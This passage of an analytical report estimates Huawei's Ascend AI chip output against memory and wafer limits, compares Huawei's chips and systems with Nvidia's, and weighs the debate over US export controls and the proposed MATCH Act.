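Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. If they were right, the second half of 2026 is the first period in which Huawei's output depends almost entirely on Chinese factories.

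### The memory limit

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies packaged beside the processor. The 910C uses eight stacks, so the 3.8 million chips in the example above would need about 31 million, far more than China has.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

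Using the same model, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could get HBM for every processor die. So they concluded that HBM, not SMIC, was the bottleneck.

Huawei has done better than the pessimistic forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches what Huawei expected to ship according to the Wall Street Journal. It divides them by their source of memory:

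| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues forecast enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000, although the 950DT needs only four stacks instead of eight. Their main mistake was to consider slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei was able to use slower memory in the 950PR by designing it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before answering. Prefill takes a lot of computation but needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than they expected.

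Epoch AI's breakdown is a modelled estimate. The 750,000 figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figure is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative evidence. The 950DT was due only in the last quarter of 2026, so a delay of a few months would push most of its 320,000 units into 2027.

SMIC would have to start only about 7,000 wafers a month to make these 1.5 million chips, assuming 50 good dies per wafer for the 950, 32 for the 910C and 80% packaging yield. It would need fewer if Huawei still had TSMC dies for the 910Cs. Every 10 million phones a year would take roughly another 2,500 wafers a month, with about 450 Kirin 9030 dies on each wafer and yields of 69% to 82%. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, though not all have chips this advanced.

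Phone and Ascend chips could therefore use most of a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. This would explain why analysts call HBM the bottleneck while other Chinese designers complain that they cannot get wafers. Huawei has priority at SMIC but is short of memory, while the other designers are short of both wafers and memory.

The memory shortage should ease. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI, CXMT will devote 30,000 of its memory wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so the extra HBM will take time to reach customers. It also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese designers expand. But if memory supply grows nearly this fast, SMIC's wafer capacity and yield will matter more for Huawei than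 they do now.

### Why official estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. He also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

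Six months later, White House officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg source. The estimate was part of the case for letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) says that President Trump saw less security risk in the sales because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Tom's Hardware compares the estimate with reports that Huawei planned to make only 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

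Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell, had given the government its own figures. It estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025 and that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of that year, according to The Wire China. These are the main estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Year | Ascend chips | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Huawei's production capacity |
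| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished chips, with TSMC and SMIC dies |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Sales |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips, with all kinds of memory |
| White House officials | 2026 | "A few million" | 910Cs Huawei could make |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Over 5 million | 910Cs if HBM were unlimited |

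For 2025, much of the difference probably comes from the TSMC dies. An August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) describes the Commerce Department's 200,000 as what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously". If Kessler meant the same, his figure leaves out chips with TSMC dies, while the 805,000 includes them, and the two numbers could both be roughly right. But Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 significantly off the mark because they thought SMIC could make far more dies.

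The Commerce figure looks low for what SMIC's factories could make. At a 40% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, 200,000 910Cs a year take only about 1,300 wafers a month. Even at a 20% die yield, they take 2,600. SMIC almost certainly had more advanced capacity than that, so the department must have assumed that SMIC would give most of it to other chips, that yields would be very low, or that memory would run out.

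The White House figure of three million 910Cs would require almost 20,000 wafers a month, about as many as Nikkei's sources gave for all of China's advanced chips, and 24 million HBM stacks. The estimate makes sense if SMIC expands rapidly and someone supplies the memory, but it is a poor prediction of what Huawei would ship in 2026.

Estimates also vary because sources confuse dies with chips, or one year with another. The Council on Foreign Relations gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but the memory-limited figure of 250,000 to 300,000 in SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report is for 2026. The Council's own scenarios for 2026 are 1 million chips in the median case and 2 million in the high case. Epoch AI's later estimate is halfway between the two.

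Feith cited a lower estimate in Senate testimony in June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. The estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, a B300 has 6.75 times the peak performance of an Ascend 950, so this would be roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s. The conversion is crude because the ratio between the two chips differs on other measures, but it suggests that the serious estimates for 2026 are now within a factor of about four of each other.

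### Other factories and foreign tools

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, now also matters for the country's advanced chips, though it previously specialised in older processes. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, because the government told SMIC to, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Hua Hong can reportedly make 7nm-class chips already and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That is a small volume, but it is about what the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate require.

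Huawei is also building its own supply. The Financial Times reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, and that the three factories' combined full capacity could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines. Nikkei names two Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China: PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

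A licence can transfer the recipe for N+3, but each new factory still has to find the sources of its own defects, and its first wafers will probably have lower yields than SMIC's. The factories also compete for the same engineers and scanners. N+3 takes more patterning steps than N+2, so a factory that switches to it without buying more machines will make fewer wafers.

Much of the equipment still comes from abroad. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies stockpile tools when they expect new American controls. Japan and the Netherlands often follow with their own controls months later or not at all, so their suppliers keep selling. In July 2026, a House subcommittee chair was still raising the issue of aligning allied controls on chipmaking tools (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026).

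Stockpiles help with expansion, but factories still depend on foreign suppliers because scanners need spare parts and maintenance for as long as they run. A ban on servicing, as the MATCH Act proposes, could therefore reduce the output of existing factories. China is trying to replace foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. Nikkei reports that the memory maker JHICC lets Chinese firms test new equipment on a working production line. Until Chinese tools can do the most demanding steps, targets like 100,000 wafers a month depend on the equipment foreign suppliers sell and maintain.

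In Rhodium Group's scenarios where Washington strictly enforces its controls on chips and on renting computing power abroad, the United States would have 17 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly.

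## Competition with Nvidia and the effect of export controls

China's supply of AI computing power depends on both the number of chips SMIC can make and the performance of each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak performance of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI. TSMC makes the B300 on a refined version of its 5nm-class process, so the comparison gives some idea of how much performance Huawei loses without such a process.

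Transistor density explains little of the gap, because TSMC's N5 is only about 1.2 times as dense as N+3 by SemiAnalysis's count. Die area explains more. A B300 has two dies of about 8 cm² each, close to the largest a scanner can print, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 4 cm² each. Density and area together would give the B300 about 2.4 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of 2.8 would come from Nvidia's design, power budget, clock speed and handling of low-precision numbers. If Huawei chose smaller dies because too few large ones worked, SMIC's yield problems also reduced the performance of each chip.

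Peak performance matters less when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, as it often does when a language model generates text. Another SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), also compared memory and power for the previous Ascend chip, the 910C.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough to work as one machine. Nvidia's rival system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which also includes the B300. The table shows each figure for Huawei's system as a multiple of the figure for Nvidia's. The right-hand column divides these multiples by 5.3, the ratio of 384 chips to 72, to compare the systems per chip.

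| CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 | Whole system | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power (16-bit) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Electrical power | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Each 910C does about a third of the work of a Blackwell chip, and Huawei makes up for it by using more than five times as many. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, 12 with 32 chips each and four with the switches that connect them. Copper cables suit only short distances, so Huawei uses optical links, which require 6,912 transceivers. Nvidia announced a comparable 256-chip system in 2022 but never put it into production, because its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues.

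Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computation. Patel and colleagues think China can supply the extra power, because since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by using more electricity, which China has in abundance, but also more processor dies and memory, which are in limited supply. One CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 processor dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. At 32 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, producing the dies takes 30 wafers. The 2 million memory stacks that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT in 2026 would be enough for about 650 systems. Linking the chips produces a powerful machine but does not increase China's total computing power.

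A customer who can buy Nvidia's systems can buy two and get more computing power than a CloudMatrix 384 for about half the electricity, so comparing single systems does not show that Huawei is ahead. Huawei's advantage is that more of its chips can exchange data quickly with one another, which helps when a model is spread across many chips. Patel and colleagues consider this part of the design a generation ahead of Nvidia's. However, their figures are for peak performance, and how much of it customers get also depends on software.

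### Huawei's case for scaling by signal delay

In a 2026 paper, Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, set out a broader case for advancing without EUV. Huawei calls it the tau (τ) scaling law, after the symbol engineers use for a delay. Chipmakers have traditionally measured progress by transistor size. Huawei proposes to measure it by how long a system takes to move and process data, from the switching of a transistor to the network between chips. A company that cannot shrink its transistors can still shorten those delays. Ahmad and Wagner point out that other companies do this too, calling it system-technology co-optimization.

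Wires are an obvious place to look for savings. A wire's delay depends on its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with length, so doubling the length of a plain wire roughly quadruples its delay. Designers break long wires up with repeaters, small circuits that refresh the signal, but these use space and power.

LogicFolding is Huawei's method of shortening the wires. It splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds the dies face to face, with connections so fine that they behave like another metal layer. If a square block folds perfectly into two layers, each layer has half the area and its sides are about 30% shorter (1 / √2 ≈ 0.71). Wires that crossed the whole block shrink by the same proportion, which halves the delay of a plain wire. Real blocks will gain less, because some wires are already short and others have to pass between the dies.

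Huawei aims to raise the speed of its fastest phone core from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner report that it has cores running at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in its laboratories, but the cores' power use is unknown. Speeds above these are still targets for chips in design or simulation. LogicFolding also needs new design software, because existing tools lay out circuits on a single layer. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype.

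### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's first chip under the LogicFolding name is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor with two stacked dies of about 121 mm² each. Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per mm², 54% more than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million.

Neither number is comparable with SemiAnalysis's 113.4 million for N+3, because its counting method and Huawei's give different results even for the unstacked 9030 Pro. For stacked chips, Huawei also counts the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area the stack covers. Adding a second die therefore raises the density by this measure, even if the transistors are no smaller.

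The 9050 Pro's transistor density is lower when measured over its total silicon area instead of its footprint. At 238 million transistors per mm² of footprint, it would have about 29 billion transistors on 242 mm² of silicon, or 119 million per mm². The 9030 Pro would have about 22 billion on 140 mm². By Huawei's own count, the new chip uses 73% more silicon for 33% more transistors. That may be a good trade in a phone, where space is tight, but it does not help SMIC get more transistors from each wafer.

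Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031, which lets it claim to match the density of far more advanced processes. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks dies from TSMC's newest processes, and got 460 million transistors per mm² for 2026. Huawei's competitors can also stack dies, and they can start with denser ones.

The teardown of the 9050 Pro reported by Bùi also raises doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded. The lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. This is closer to AMD's V-Cache, which puts extra memory on a separate die, than to a processor core split across two layers. Moving the cache closer to the cores can still save time and energy, but the chip is weak evidence that Huawei can fold logic.

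A cache die underneath also makes the chip easier to cool, because cache usually runs cooler than processor cores. Two layers of busy logic would be harder to cool, since heat from one has to escape through or around the other. Some of the Kirin 9030's cores could not hold their top speed even without stacking. Huawei needs LogicFolding most for AI chips, but these use far more power than phone chips, so heat may limit it most there.

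The effect on yield depends on whether Huawei tests the dies before bonding them. At the 0.14 defects per cm² used earlier, 84% of 121 mm² dies would work. If Huawei bonds only the good ones, it loses little beyond the bonding failures. If it bonds whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies to pair, and only 71% of the stacks would work. For stacks of two of the Ascend 950's 4 cm² dies, the share would be 33%, the same as for a single 8 cm² die. Huawei has not published its bonding yield.

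### Jensen Huang's argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China helps the United States. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he says licensed sales preserve American influence there, while restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

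Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But he also said that the country should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). So he accepts some limit on what China can buy, and the disagreement is over where to set it. Nvidia has an obvious interest in a high limit, and congressional committees are still investigating its China business and the smuggling of its chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

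His argument is partly right, because revenue from Huawei's captive market pays for better chips and for the software that ties customers to them. If Nvidia could sell without limits, Huawei would probably have to cut its prices or rely more on the state.

In the short term, however, the supply of memory and wafers limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Ascends. The Institute for Progress estimate cited earlier puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of no more than 160,000 B300s. Selling China that many B300s would therefore give it at least twice the computing power it would get from Huawei alone.

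Huang's case is stronger over a longer period, when extra revenue can fund new factories. But China was funding its own chip industry anyway, and it may keep favouring Huawei even if Nvidia returns. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200s there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips last quarter.

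### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations made this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and the Institute for Progress's estimate of Huawei's output supports it. But in Rhodium Group's scenarios, the size of the gap in 2030 depends heavily on how fast China's own production grows, even with strict enforcement.

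Nvidia also leads companies that face no export controls, so its lead over Huawei does not by itself show that the controls caused the gap. Supporters of the controls need to show that China would have had much more computing power without them. Huawei's history is good evidence for this. Its 2020 flagship phone chip, the Kirin 9000, used TSMC's N5 process, and its 2025 flagship chip used a less dense one. Without the controls, Huawei would very probably have moved to TSMC's newer processes, as Apple and Nvidia did.

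Production estimates can also overstate the gap, since they leave out American chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

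Critics answer that SMIC has kept advancing, and that the controls gave China a reason to build what it used to buy. Chinese experts quoted in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said further restrictions could prompt more homegrown innovation. In design software, for example, Huawei lost access to the main American tools, built its own with Chinese partners, and has shipped several phone chips designed without the American ones.

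N+3 shows that the controls failed to stop SMIC at 7nm. For the controls to have backfired, SMIC would have to be further ahead than it would have been with EUV machines and unrestricted supplies, which is hard to believe of the process itself. The controls more plausibly helped Chinese toolmakers and design software companies, whose customers would otherwise have kept buying from established foreign suppliers. The controls could have helped these companies while still reducing the number of AI chips China has.

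Ahmad and Wagner take a position between the two. They think China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, but that its chips could still matter strategically if they become good enough for phones, networks, security-sensitive work and running AI models. They also warn that controls aimed at SMIC will become less effective as its processes spread to other factories.

Patel and colleagues blame leaks in the export controls. They reported that by April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910B and 910C chips, all of which contained TSMC dies. Huawei had obtained the dies by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues also cite Huawei's use of Korean memory and SMIC's use of foreign machines.

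Patel and colleagues also describe a way around the memory controls. The rules banned exports of the memory stacks on their own but allowed chips that contained them if the chips stayed below a performance limit. Faraday, a design company, had Samsung's stacks packaged with a cheap logic die, then shipped the packages to China. Patel and colleagues think the makers used weak solder so that buyers could easily remove the memory. Their evidence includes a jump in a Samsung distributor's revenue, which is similar to Epoch AI's evidence for smuggling.

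This explanation holds only if China's progress depends on supplies that better enforcement could have stopped. The case is strong for Ascend output up to 2025, since the TSMC dies alone could have covered nearly all of it. It is weaker for N+3, because Chinese engineers developed that process themselves, though with foreign machines, many of them bought legally. Ascend output in 2027 should give a clearer answer. If it keeps growing after the foreign dies and memory run out, the leaks mostly gave Huawei more time, although SMIC would still rely on imported tools.

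### Proposals to restrict tools and servicing

Congress is close to acting on those tools. Members introduced the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, in April 2026. By July they had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott backed the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says this was the last approval they needed to join the package. The measures are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

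Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing provision. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools, but the new one would let them do so with American permission. The effect on SMIC would depend on how often the Commerce Department granted it.

Limits on new machines would take longer to matter, and would matter more if SMIC moves to a denser process. If a process needs 25% more exposures per wafer and the scanners are already in constant use, the factory makes 20% fewer wafers. SMIC could make up the difference only by buying more scanners or using its existing ones more efficiently.

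The other two measures concern finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips they ship abroad.

If allied governments missed the 150-day deadline for matching the equipment rules, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch government opposes extending American controls in this way. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limits on sales would only make Chinese toolmakers develop faster. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

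The 150 days would also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, as they did with Samsung's memory in December 2024. Scanners take much longer to build than memory, so buyers are unlikely to stockpile them on that scale, but spare parts are easier to hoard.
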